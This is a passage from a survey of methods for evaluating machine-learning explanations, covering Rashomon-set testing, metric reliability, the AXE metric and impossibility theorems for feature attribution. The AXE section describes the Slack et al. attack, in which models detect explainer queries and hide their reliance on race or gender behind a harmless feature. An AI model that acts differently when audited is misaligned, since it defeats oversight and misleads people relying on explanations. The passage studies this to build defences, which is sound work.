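Many models can fit the same data about equally well, and together they form a Rashomon set. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) uses these sets to test explainers. Metamorphic testing comes from software engineering, where programmers who don't know a program's correct output can still check that its outputs relate to each other as they should.

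Researchers trained 85 models to predict house prices in California from 8 features, and another 85 to predict the quality of red wines from 11 features. They kept every model whose error was within 15% of the best model's, which left 16 for housing and 27 for wine. They then shifted one feature at a time by a fixed amount and checked five relations between the attributions and the model's response. The table gives the share of cases in which each relation did not hold.

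| Expected relation | Housing, SHAP | Housing, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting the top feature moves the output more than shifting the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| If two models share a top feature, shifting it moves both outputs the same way | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| If two models have different top features, each is more sensitive to its own than the other model is | 76% | 72% | 66% | too few cases |
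| Shifting a feature with almost no importance changes almost nothing | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| The top two features move the output in proportion to their attributions | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

Both explainers usually distinguish the most important feature from the least important one, but the sizes of their attributions poorly predict how much the output will change. About three in ten features they rate as irrelevant still noticeably affect the output or the explanation.

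Spieker and colleagues warn that a broken relation does not necessarily mean the explainer is wrong. The relations test sensitivity, whereas SHAP measures how much each feature contributed to the output. As with OpenXAI's logistic regression, sensitivity and contribution can rank the same features in opposite orders without either ranking being wrong, which may be why LIME does slightly better on several of the relations. All 43 models are also built from decision trees, whose outputs change in jumps, so a shift may cross a threshold for one feature but fall just short of one for another.

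The third relation applies when equally accurate models get different explanations. It has two conditions, one for each model. If each condition held half the time by chance, 75% of cases would break the relation, and the housing figures are almost exactly that. So when SHAP or LIME gave different top features for two housing models, the difference was no better than chance at showing which model was more sensitive to which feature. The top features differed in only 10% of the comparisons for SHAP and 3% for LIME.

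On the wine dataset, LIME ranked the same feature first for all 27 models on almost every input, while SHAP's top features differed in 12% of the comparisons. One feature may dominate every good model of this dataset, or LIME may smooth away differences between models, which would be a mild form of the failure that Adebayo and colleagues were looking for. Spieker and colleagues leave the question open. Shuffling the wine scores and training a few more models on them would help to settle it, because there would be no good reason for LIME to rank the same feature first for those models.

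## Experiments that test the metrics themselves

LATEC showed on a large scale that metrics meant to measure the same property often rank explainers differently. Shanklin and colleagues think this happens because the metrics check different claims, but some metrics may also be bad at checking any claim. Researchers can look for such faults without knowing the correct explanation. If they deliberately damage an explanation, a faithfulness metric should give it a worse score. If they repeat an evaluation under nearly the same conditions, the explainers should keep roughly the same order. Two metrics of the same property should also mostly agree.

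Psychologists have a similar problem, because they can't check an anxiety questionnaire against a person's true level of anxiety. They distinguish validity (a test measures what it is supposed to) from reliability (it gives consistent results). A bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too high is reliable but not valid.

### Reliability tests borrowed from psychology

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tested the reliability of metrics for image heatmaps. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 and explained 10,000 test images with four explainers, including a gradient method and a version of SHAP. An edge detector served as a control. They scored the heatmaps with AOPC, removing either the most or the least important pixels first, and with a faithfulness correlation that removes one pixel at a time. Removed pixels were replaced with either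 the average colour or a random one.

Each image in effect acts as a judge who ranks the explainers. Tomsett and colleagues measured the agreement between these judges with Krippendorff's α,

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance),

which is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings agree no more than random ones would. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, for AOPC with the most important pixels removed first and replaced by the average colour. With random colours it fell to 0.22. Even the 0.48 is flattering, because it includes the edge detector, which the images ranked low fairly consistently. Without it, α was 0.37.

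A low α doesn't prove that a metric is faulty, since an explainer may really be better on some images than on others. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) takes up the same tests and describes identical rankings on every image as the ideal, but that would be correct only if one explainer were always better. Even so, when α is low, an average over thousands of images is a poor guide to which explainer will do best on the next one.

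A clearer fault appeared when Tomsett and colleagues removed the least important pixels first. The ranking reversed, and among the best was the edge detector, which gives little importance to large areas of plain colour. Painting those areas with the average colour removes little that the network needs. Across images, the scores from the two orders were positively correlated, by between 0.11 and 0.77 depending on the explainer. A high AOPC is good for one order and bad for the other, so if the correlations use raw scores, as they seem to, a heatmap that did well on one test tended to do badly on the other. One possible reason is that the network loses confidence quickly on some images whichever pixels are removed.

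Tomsett and colleagues used one network and one dataset, and they present the results as proof that metrics can be unreliable, not that they always are.

### Small changes and disruptive ones

*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) introduced MetaQuantus, software that changes the input or the network's weights and records the effect on a metric. A minor change, such as noise of at most 0.001 per pixel, leaves the predicted class the same, while a disruptive change alters it. A metric's scores and its ranking of explainers should stay the same after minor changes, and its scores should be clearly different, and worse, after disruptive ones. MetaQuantus rates the metric on each of these four criteria from 0 to 1 and averages the ratings.

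Ten metrics had averages between 0.48 and 0.70 on ImageNet, with faithfulness correlation last. After minor changes, the three explainers kept their places in its ranking only 33–34% of the time, which is what random rankings would give. With pixel-flipping, a deletion test, they kept their places 71–72% of the time. The pointing game's scores got worse in only 3% of cases when the weights changed drastically. Hedström and colleagues suggest that a bad explanation can easily hit a large marked region by luck. The score is also either 0 or 1, so an explanation that already missed the object can't do any worse.

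The four measures are more informative separately than as an average. One of them is the average p-value from a test that compares scores before and after a minor change. If the change has no systematic effect, p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a good metric will usually score about 0.5 on this measure. As a check, Hedström and colleagues also created a sham metric that returns the same numbers whatever the input. It scored 1 on both measures of resistance to minor changes and 0 on both measures of response to disruption, for an average of 0.5, which is slightly higher than faithfulness correlation's average on ImageNet.

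The disruptive test also has a flaw. An explainer that correctly describes a trained network might describe a scrambled one just as correctly. A valid metric would then give both explanations a high score, and MetaQuantus would count this against the metric. Hedström and colleagues themselves warn that reliability doesn't imply validity. Damaging the explanation instead of the model avoids the problem, because the damaged explanation really is worse.

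### Rebuilding a model's predictions from an explanation

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, damaged explanations in this way to test six metrics, including their own. Their metric resembles forward simulation, but uses arithmetic instead of people to predict the model's output. If an explanation describes how each feature affects the output, adding up the effects should reproduce the output for cases new to the explainer.

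They applied it to SHAP, LIME and two methods that draw a curve for each feature. Partial dependence sets a feature to one value in every record, such as age 30, averages the model's outputs, and repeats this for other values. Accumulated local effects (ALE) divides the feature's range into narrow intervals, measures the average change in output across each interval using only the records in it, and adds up the changes. This avoids most of the impossible combinations of feature values that partial dependence creates.

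SHAP and LIME explain single records, so Selbæk and Hammer sorted the records into 20 bins by the value of a feature and averaged the attributions in each bin to get a curve. LIME's coefficients are slopes, so they first multiplied each one by the feature's distance from its average. The rebuilt prediction for a new case x is

g(x) = a + c₁(x₁) + c₂(x₂) + … + cₚ(xₚ),

where cⱼ is the curve for feature j and the constant a makes the average prediction correct. Nothing else is fitted. The score is R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that g reproduces. It is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for a rule that always predicts the average, and negative for anything worse than that rule.

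The study covers 13 real tabular datasets, 9 synthetic designs and four model families: random forests, gradient boosting, neural networks and support vector machines. The table gives average scores on the real datasets. For the "shuffled" column, Selbæk and Hammer assigned each curve's effects to the wrong feature values, so the effect of being 20 might go to people aged 60. For the last column, they multiplied each curve by a constant chosen by least squares.

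| Explainer | R², intact | R², shuffled | R², intact and rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | −0.416 | 0.823 |
| ALE | 0.713 | −0.741 | 0.806 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | −0.654 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | −0.218 | 0.762 |

All four scores fall sharply when the effects are shuffled, so the metric depends on the explanation's content. The differences between explainers are less robust. LIME's fitting procedure shrinks its coefficients, which makes its curves too flat, and rescaling corrects this. SHAP's lead over LIME then falls from 0.258 to 0.061, and its lead over partial dependence from 0.096 to 0.018. The first column matters for users who read attributions as amounts, while the last is fairer to LIME if users look only at the direction and shape of an effect.

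As a control, Selbæk and Hammer made curves without an explainer by averaging the model's outputs in each bin. After rescaling, these curves scored 0.781, below SHAP, ALE and partial dependence. They write that the control scored below every explanation method, but their comparison leaves out LIME, which scored lower, at 0.762 after rescaling. Most of the R² can therefore be obtained without an explainer, and the explainers add at most about 0.04.

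Selbæk and Hammer also warn against the shortcut of evaluating SHAP by predicting a new case from the SHAP totals of similar cases, because invented attributions with the same totals would score equally well. The same objection applies to SHAP's fidelity scores in the 2021 survey by Bodria and colleagues.

### The best additive summary

Selbæk and Hammer prove that if the features are independent, the sum of a model's partial dependence curves approximates the model at least as well, in average squared error, as any other sum of one-feature curves.

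The proof divides the model's output into a constant, one term for each feature, and interaction terms that depend on several features together. When features are independent, these terms are uncorrelated, and no sum of one-feature curves can reproduce any part of the interactions. The best additive summary therefore keeps the constant and the one-feature terms and drops the interactions. The term for feature j is the average output among cases with a given value of j, minus the overall average. Under independence, the average among those cases equals the average output after setting j to that value in every record, which is how partial dependence is calculated.

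In the earlier loan model, a short credit history and a large loan together add 0.3 to the refusal score, but neither adds anything alone. If we consider only this part of the model, and each sign is independently present for half of the applicants, the rebuilt score is 0.225 for applicants with both signs, 0.075 for those with one and −0.075 for those with neither. The true values are 0.3, 0 and 0, so R² is two thirds. By the theorem, no additive explanation can do better, and the remaining third of the variance comes from the interaction.

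The theorem fails when features are dependent, sometimes badly. Suppose a model multiplies two features, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Both partial dependence curves are flat because each averages over the other feature, whose mean is 0. If the features are independent, no additive summary can achieve an R² above 0. If they are always equal, the output is x², which one curve could reproduce exactly, but the partial dependence curves are still flat. When SHAP fills in missing features as if they were independent, it gives each feature (x² − 1)/2. Adding these two curves to the average output, 1, gives exactly x², for an R² of 1.

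The experiments show the same pattern. SHAP scored slightly lower than partial dependence on all five synthetic designs with independent features, by 0.005 on average. It scored higher on 12 of the 13 real datasets, where features are correlated. However, a higher score does not establish which explanation is better. In the multiplication example, partial dependence correctly shows that changing one feature alone makes no difference on average, while SHAP's curves reproduce the outputs because the two features move together in the data.

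The theorem also implies that rescaling can't help when features are independent, so Selbæk and Hammer suggest using the gain from rescaling as a sign of dependence. On synthetic data with independent features, the gain was within 0.4% of zero for three of the four model families. With a correlation of 0.85 between features, it ranged from 4% for random forests to 59% for neural networks. This test can miss dependence, because multiplying a flat curve by a constant leaves it flat, as in the example with two equal features. Selbæk and Hammer also estimate that leaving the curves unscaled lowers R² by only 1–2% at correlations typical of real data. This conflicts with their results on real datasets, where rescaling raised the score of partial dependence from 0.702 to 0.805, or about 15%.

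A low score can mean that the explanation is bad or that the model depends on interactions that no additive explanation can describe. When features are independent, the partial dependence score shows how well an additive explanation could do, which separates the two cases. On the real datasets, 48% of the other explainers' scores exceeded it, so it did not work as a ceiling. The metric also averages attributions into curves, which discards differences between applicants of the same age or income, so it can't be used to check whether the explanation for one refused applicant is right.

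Selbæk and Hammer left out one real dataset on which partial dependence did so badly for one model that the result dominated the averages. They acknowledge that this removes the clearest real example of the failure their theorem describes.

### Six metrics and a shuffled explanation

To test the metrics, Selbæk and Hammer made four damaged versions of every explanation on the real datasets. Three had increasing amounts of random noise added to the curves, and the fourth was shuffled. The table shows how often each metric scored the intact explanation better than the damaged one. Random guessing would give 0.5.

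| Metric | Least noise | Most noise | Shuffled | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.940 | 0.994 | 0.998 | 0.980 |
| Rebuilt predictions (R²) | 0.932 | 0.981 | 0.995 | 0.967 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.957 | 0.961 | 0.956 | 0.958 |
| Infidelity | 0.757 | 0.962 | 0.347 | 0.738 |
| Sparseness | 0.368 | 0.364 | 0.291 | 0.346 |
| Complexity (entropy) | 0.341 | 0.338 | 0.283 | 0.324 |

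Infidelity usually gave the shuffled explanation a better score than the intact one. Selbæk and Hammer think this is because infidelity, as they computed it, depends largely on the size of the attributions, which shuffling preserves. If so, infidelity's good results with noise may be misleading, because noise makes attributions larger as well as less accurate. The small size of the input changes may also have contributed. For small changes, the attribution with the lowest infidelity is close to the gradient, which is not what these four explainers return.

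Sparseness and complexity both measure how far an explanation concentrates importance on a few features. Noise tends to inflate the importance of some features at random, which concentrates the explanation and improves both scores. This is a good reason not to average these scores with faithfulness scores into one overall grade, though it isn't a defect in the formulas, which aren't meant to measure faithfulness.

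Max-sensitivity did well even though it measures stability rather than correctness. It finds the largest change in an explanation when the input changes slightly. Noise and shuffling make curves jagged, and jagged curves change abruptly from one input to the next. Max-sensitivity would probably miss a smooth but wrong curve, such as the correct one turned upside down.

Selbæk and Hammer do not claim that their metric is better than faithfulness correlation, and the difference between the two could easily be due to chance. Their test also favours their own metric somewhat, because they damaged the curves that the metric uses to rebuild the predictions.

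Faithfulness correlation came first here but last in MetaQuantus. The two tests involve different tasks, and recognising a shuffled explanation is much easier than ranking several reasonable ones consistently. A metric that passes the shuffling test may therefore still be useless for choosing between SHAP and LIME. The data also differ, since these tables have at most 57 features and an ImageNet photograph has many thousands of pixels.

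### Models that predict alike

Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* that when two models make similar predictions for different reasons, a metric should also reward explanations that reveal the difference, because people often need explanations to choose between such models. For example, two lending models might make nearly the same decisions, one using income and the other using race.

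Comparing every explanation with one fixed answer can reward an explainer for ignoring the model. If a benchmark treats the region people marked in a photograph as correct for every model, an explainer can raise its score by returning that region whichever model it explains. Rawal and colleagues make a similar point about linear models, where benchmarks such as OpenXAI use the coefficients as ground truth. A model with coefficients 0.7 and 0.3 depends more heavily on its first feature than one with 0.5 and 0.3, but metrics that compare only ranks and signs give any explanation the same score for both models.

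They also require explanations of real cases to depend only on how the model treats realistic inputs. This rules out ordinary removal tests. Their own metric, AXE, uses only records from the dataset:

1. Take the n most important features from the explanation of one record.
2. Find the k records most similar to it on those features alone.
3. Predict the model's output for the record from its outputs for those neighbours.
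4. Repeat for every record and report how often the prediction is right.

Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on models built to produce misleading explanations, using an attack that Slack and colleagues published in 2019. Each model bases its decisions about real people on a protected feature, either race or gender. When LIME and SHAP query the model with artificial inputs, it detects them and uses a harmless feature instead, so the explanation names the harmless feature. The researchers built ten such models on three datasets about credit and crime, and checked whether each metric scored an explanation naming the protected feature above one naming a harmless feature.

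AXE scored the correct explanations above the false ones for all ten models, giving the correct ones between 0.955 and 1 and the false ones no more than 0.765. Prediction gap on important features (PGI) failed to do this for three models. Prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU), where a small change in output is good, failed for seven. Both prediction-gap metrics also query the model with artificial inputs, so they are vulnerable to the same manipulation as the explainers.

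The test suits AXE very well, because a single feature decides every real case and the harmless features predict the output much less accurately. Correlated features are harder for AXE to tell apart. In the earlier example of 100 applicants, the lender's model uses only car ownership. If we compare each applicant with everyone who has the same value for the feature in the explanation, the explanation "no car" scores 1 and the false explanation "no job" scores 0.95. If the applicants with cars were exactly those with jobs, both explanations would score 1.

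AXE also falls short of the requirement that motivated it. It uses only the model's outputs for the records in the dataset. If one model relies on whether an applicant has a car, another relies on whether the applicant has a job, and they agree on every record, any given explanation gets the same AXE score for both. Only inputs outside the dataset, such as an applicant with a car and no job, could distinguish the two models, and AXE excludes such inputs to guard against deception.

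### Agreement with marked regions

Metrics that compare heatmaps with regions marked by people seem to leave researchers fewer decisions, but *Unpacking the Evaluators* (Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia, 2026) lists those that remain. People can mark the object's full area, its outline, a box around it or a single point. The metric can measure overlap, distance, the position of the highest peak or the share of attribution inside the region. A soft version uses the attribution values, while a hard version keeps only the pixels above a threshold and treats them alike.

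Suppose a heatmap gives 0.5 to one pixel inside the marked region and 0.05 to each of ten pixels outside it. The soft share inside the region is 50%. The hard share is 100% with a threshold that keeps only the top pixel, and 9% with one that keeps all eleven.

Karagoz and colleagues applied four explainers to drawings of simple flat shapes, three-dimensional versions of them, brain scans and chest scans. They ranked combinations of explainer and reference using soft metrics, then again using hard ones. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, was 0.67 for the flat shapes, 0.42 for the three-dimensional shapes and the brain scans, and −0.17 for the chest scans. Switching metrics changed the best reference for one of the four explainers on the flat shapes and for three on the chest scans.

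One recommendation is to match the metric to the explainer, using overlap metrics for heatmaps that cover whole regions and point-based metrics for scattered ones. This may work for studying a single explainer, but in a comparison it would give each explainer the test on which it does best.

Karagoz and colleagues also caution that a good match between an explanation and a marked region does not establish faithfulness. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) give an example from brain scans. They trained networks to recognise three kinds of tumour, with and without an extra objective that encourages Grad-CAM maps to move with the image when it is flipped or cropped.

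| Measure | Good score | Ordinary training | With the extra objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest peak inside the tumour | High | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of attribution inside the tumour | High | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion area | High | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion area | Low | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| IROF | High | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The maps overlapped more with the tumours, but of the three faithfulness metrics, insertion improved, deletion got worse and the third stayed the same. The changes in insertion and deletion are no larger than the variation between groups of patients. The areas under both curves would also rise if the new networks were more confident, so the two changes may be unrelated to the explanations.

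Better overlap with the tumour would not necessarily mean more faithful maps on this dataset, because earlier research found that a model can identify the tumour type from other parts of these scans. For pituitary tumours, both versions of the network were right more than 94% of the time, yet at most 13% of the maps peaked inside the tumour. The maps that peaked outside it may be poor explanations, or they may correctly show that the networks use other parts of the scan. The study covers one dataset, one type of network and one random seed.

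### Settings that favour a method

Every setting that researchers are free to choose gives them a chance to favour their own explainer. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) demonstrates this on handwritten digits with a removal test in which a lower score is better, changing only what replaces the removed pixels.

| Explainer | Random noise | Blurring |
|---|---|---|
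| Gradient (saliency) | **20.23** | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |
| LRP | 25.19 | **19.31** |

LRP ranks last when the replacement is noise and first when it is blurring. Both replacements are common in published research, so a reader would have no reason to suspect either.

A faithfulness test has at least three other settings: how many pixels to remove at a time, how to turn the curve into one number, and how to rescale the attributions beforehand. Three reasonable options for each of the four settings give 81 versions of the test. Wickstrøm and colleagues treat the choice as an optimisation problem. One form of manipulation searches the accepted settings for the combination that gives a chosen explainer its best score. The other maximises that explainer's score minus the sum of the other explainers' scores, so it can select settings that lower the others' scores without raising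 the chosen explainer's.

*Bridging the Gap in XAI* (2025) notes that manipulation can be accidental, and a researcher who tries a few settings and keeps the one that "works" may produce the same result as a deliberate search. Tuning an explainer for a particular metric can also raise its score without making it more faithful.

Wickstrøm and colleagues consider metrics based on marked regions harder to manipulate because they usually have at most one setting. Each formula does have few settings, but Karagoz and colleagues' results show that evaluators still have a lot of freedom in choosing the reference, the formula and the threshold.

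Wickstrøm and colleagues propose the Mean Resilience Rank, which ranks explainers across many settings so that a single favourable one has little effect. The ranking still depends on which settings are included. A list with five kinds of blurring and one kind of noise, for example, would favour LRP on the digits. Researchers could limit this problem by publishing the list before they compute any scores. They could also drop any setting under which the metric scores shuffled explanations above intact ones, a check that doesn't depend on which explainer they prefer.

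## What has been proved about explainers and their evaluation

Publishing the settings in advance stops researchers from picking a test that suits their explainer, but the explanation may still lack the information a user wants. Several theorems show when it must lack this information, whichever metric the researchers choose. They all depend on assumptions about the model, the explainer and the user's question.

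### Two models with the same attribution

Take two models of a single feature z,

f(z) = z and g(z) = 4z − 3z²,

and explain their outputs at z = 1, with 0 as the baseline value. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. An explainer is complete if its attributions always add up to the change in output, so with only one feature, every complete explainer returns 1 for both models. But the slope at the input is +1 for f and −2 for g, which peaks at z = 2/3 and then falls. Raising z slightly would raise one output and lower the other, and nobody could tell which from the attribution.

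*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this for explainers that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Linear means that the attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of their separate attributions. Suppose a rule uses the attribution to decide whether the output rises or falls with z. If the rule gives "rises" with probability p when the attribution is 1, it is right about f with probability p and right about g with probability 1 − p. These probabilities always add up to 1, the same total as for a coin toss. According to the theorem, no rule that uses only these attributions can guarantee a higher total when the class of possible models is rich enough.

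The construction also works with many features. SHAP and Integrated Gradients give zero to any feature the model ignores, so if a model is a sum of one-feature curves, each attribution depends only on how much that feature's curve rises between the baseline and the input. Each curve can keep the same rise and still bend up or down near the input. The model class must be flexible enough to allow these bends, which neural networks easily are, and the baseline must be far enough from the input to leave room for them.

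An auditor faces the same problem, because a zero attribution for a protected feature doesn't guarantee that the model ignores it. For example, the model 4z − 4z² outputs 0 at both the baseline z = 0 and the input z = 1, so z gets an attribution of zero, although the slope at the input is −4.

The theorem limits what people can infer from the numbers SHAP returns, even though SHAP meets both of the theorem's requirements. Sarpong and Commey instead summarise the theorem as showing that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is a different claim.

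Extra queries to the model can settle the question. At z = 0.99 and z = 1.01, f outputs 0.99 and 1.01, while g outputs about 1.02 and 0.98. Two queries are enough here because both curves are smooth, but a model with many small wiggles would need more. We could draw random increases in z from the range that interests the user and count how many raise the output. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that, for any model, about 740 draws estimate this share to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, and about 18,400 estimate it to within 1 point. Even the larger number takes little compute for most tabular models. Bilodeau and colleagues also analyse a test based on repeated queries.

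The plain gradient also answers the question about slopes correctly. It escapes the theorem because it is not complete.

A good score on a removal test therefore doesn't qualify an explainer for every use. SHAP's values may closely match the effect of resetting features to their baseline values and still be useless for deciding whether a slightly smaller loan would help. But the theorem concerns guarantees, and if most lending models respond steadily to income, a positive attribution for income will usually go with a positive slope. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove an average-case result, but any average depends on which models are likely, and there is no agreed probability distribution for trained networks.

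### No explainer is best for every change to the input

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight common explainers all fit a linear model to the black-box model around one input. Each explainer minimises

E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)],

where f is the black-box model, g the linear one, x₀ the input, ξ a random change to it and ℓ the error. The explainers differ in the changes they consider, which Han and colleagues call the neighbourhood, and in whether g has to match f's outputs or its gradients.

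| Explainer | Changes to the input | What the linear model matches |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Features set to zero at random, with LIME's weights | Outputs |
| Kernel SHAP | Features set to zero at random, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | One feature at a time | Outputs |
| C-LIME (LIME for continuous features) | Gaussian noise | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise | Gradients |
| Plain gradient | Gaussian noise, shrunk towards nothing | Gradients |
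| Integrated Gradients | Whole input scaled by a factor from 0 to 1 | Gradients |
| Gradient × Input | Whole input scaled by a factor close to 1 | Gradients |

The model g(z) = 4z − 3z² shows how the choice of neighbourhood can change which explanation is more accurate. At z = 1, the gradient gives a line with slope −2, while Integrated Gradients gives a line with slope 1. At z = 1.1, the model outputs 0.77. The gradient's line predicts 0.8, and the Integrated Gradients line predicts 1.1. At z = 0, the model outputs 0, which the Integrated Gradients line predicts exactly, while the gradient's line predicts 3. The gradient would therefore score better on a test that adds a little noise, and Integrated Gradients would score better on one that resets features to zero.

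Han and colleagues turn this into a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the smallest maximum error that any linear model can achieve over all possible inputs. However accurate an explanation is in one neighbourhood, there is another where its maximum error is at least d. This is because every linear model has an error of at least d at some input, and we can choose a neighbourhood that contains that input.

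However, that input could be anywhere, including among impossible applicants such as the 19-year-old with thirty years of employment, so the theorem alone does not prove that an explainer must do badly in any neighbourhood people care about.

An experiment by Han and colleagues gives better evidence of a practical conflict. They explained a neural network's predictions of life expectancy from 20 features of a country, using 100 test cases, and changed the features that each explainer ranked least important. When they replaced them with zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. The pattern also held when they changed the top features, and on data about home-equity loans.

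An overall ranking therefore depends on the mix of tests. Suppose explainer A always comes first and B second when a test resets features to zero, and the order reverses when a test adds noise. With seven tests of the first kind and three of the second, A has an average rank of 1.3 and B 1.7. If those numbers were swapped, B would win by the same margin. LATEC averages over 20 metrics, but its ranking still depends on which 20 were chosen. A ranking can still identify explainers that lose in every neighbourhood, such as one that returns random numbers. The theorem also allows a universal winner when the black-box model is itself linear. Han and colleagues' account doesn't cover some popular methods, including Grad-CAM, Guided Backprop and DeepLIFT.

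They suggest choosing explainers that recover the model exactly when it is linear. For continuous features, this favours the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME, which return the coefficients, over LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which return each coefficient multiplied by the feature's value. This preference is debatable because, as in OpenXAI's test, both results describe the linear model correctly.

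A stronger argument against relying only on removal is that an explainer that only switches features on and off cannot detect how the output changes in between. For example, if the model is sin(πz) and the input is z = 1, the output is 0 whether the feature is present or removed.

### Useful advice sometimes has to jump

A refused applicant may want an explanation that shows what to change, and researchers usually want similar applicants to get similar explanations. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that no attribution method can always meet both requirements.

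An attribution is recourse sensitive if it points towards a change that is within the user's reach and improves the outcome by enough. If several directions would work, any of them is acceptable, and if none would, the attribution can be anything. An attribution is robust if it is continuous, that is, if it never jumps as the input changes gradually. Continuity is a weaker requirement than a low score on the stability metrics, which also limits how fast an explanation changes.

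The model x² is enough to illustrate the proof. Suppose a user can move x by at most 1 and wants to raise the output by at least 0.5. Moving right by 1 raises it by 2x + 1, so moving right works only if x is at least −0.25. By symmetry, moving left works only if x is at most 0.25. The attribution must therefore be negative below −0.25 and positive above 0.25. If it is continuous, it must be zero at some point in between. An attribution of zero amounts to advising the user to do nothing, although any user in that range could reach the goal by moving.

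For the full theorem, Fokkema and colleagues assume that the user's satisfaction depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change. They also assume that some improvement is possible, that the user isn't already satisfied in every case and that the input space has enough room for the construction. Under these assumptions, there is always a continuous model for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and robust.

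Existing explainers fail in different ways. SmoothGrad is continuous, but its attribution for x² is 2x, which is zero at x = 0 and so gives the user no direction to move in. For the bell curve e^(−x²), Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives a negative attribution everywhere except at the peak. A user to the right of the peak who wants a lower output has to move further right, but the negative attribution points left, towards higher outputs.

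Counterfactuals give useful advice but can change abruptly between similar inputs. Suppose a lender refuses everyone inside a circle of radius 1 centred at the origin, where the axes are two rescaled features. The shortest way out is 0.99 to the right for an applicant at (0.01, 0) and 0.99 to the left for one at (−0.01, 0). The applicants are 0.02 apart and their explanations 1.98 apart, so the local Lipschitz estimate is at least 99. A benchmark would count that as severe instability, although both applicants got the best possible advice. Fokkema and colleagues would put recourse ahead of stability when the two conflict.

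They also show the problem with profile photographs. Their model accepts a photograph only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. For one rejected picture, LIME, SHAP, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all gave maps with the same value everywhere. Following such a map means brightening or darkening the whole picture equally, or leaving it alone, and none of these changes the contrast.

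The conflict disappears if the accepted region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two accepted applicants stays inside it. Every refused applicant then has a single nearest accepted point, which moves gradually as the applicant's features change. Linear models always meet this condition, but adding one squared feature can break it. Applicants with two equally near accepted points form an infinitely thin set, but applicants just to either side of it also get very different advice from each other, so the problem isn't rare. A more promising solution is to return all the useful directions instead of one. At the centre of the circle, the explanation would then be that any direction works.

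### Restrictions that make explanations informative

The question about f and g could have been settled by a bound M on the absolute value of the model's second derivative. With such a bound, the attribution from 0 to 1 differs from the slope at 1 by at most M/2, so an attribution of 1 guarantees a positive slope whenever M is below 2. For f, M is 0, so the attribution equals the slope. For g, M is 6, so the two can differ by up to 3, which is the actual difference.

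Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove a version for many features. They consider explainers that are complete and linear, ignore unused features, and do not change abruptly when the model changes slightly. For a smooth model, any such explainer returns the gradient multiplied by the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder at most proportional to M. These explainers therefore give nearly the same answer for nearly linear models, so their agreement is weak evidence that any one of them suits the user's purpose.

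Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that the axioms are too restrictive and keep only linearity. They define attributions for simple models, which output 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, and add these attributions up to explain more complicated models. Different definitions of the attributions for box models lead to different existing explainers, so users still have to choose what importance means. Selbæk and Hammer proved that summed partial dependence curves are the best additive summary of a model when features are independent, but not when they are dependent.

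Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, extend the negative results to more explainers. They start with every model in some class that gives the applicant the same output, then keep only those that would also get the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining models are less flexible as a group than the ones they started with. They measure flexibility by Rademacher complexity, which is how closely, on average, the best model in the group can match random labels on random inputs.

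| Explainer | Class in which it is not informative | Class in which it is informative |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions | Functions with limited slope and curvature |
| Counterfactuals | All differentiable functions | Functions with limited slope |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees of limited depth |
| Anchors with precision below 1 | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees of limited depth |

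The gradient fails because a differentiable function can have any slope at one point and return to its earlier path almost immediately, so nothing about other applicants can be inferred from that slope. SHAP uses a wider range of inputs, but its values for one applicant depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with that applicant. When features are continuous, random applicants almost never share one, so a deep enough tree can give them any outputs without changing the SHAP values.

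Günther and colleagues conclude that local explanations are meaningless unless the developer also vouches that the model is simple or the explanation is stable. That goes further than the proofs, since the gradient still gives the correct slope for the applicant in question, and trained models are not arbitrary members of these huge classes. On the other hand, "informative" is a weak requirement, because any reduction in flexibility counts.

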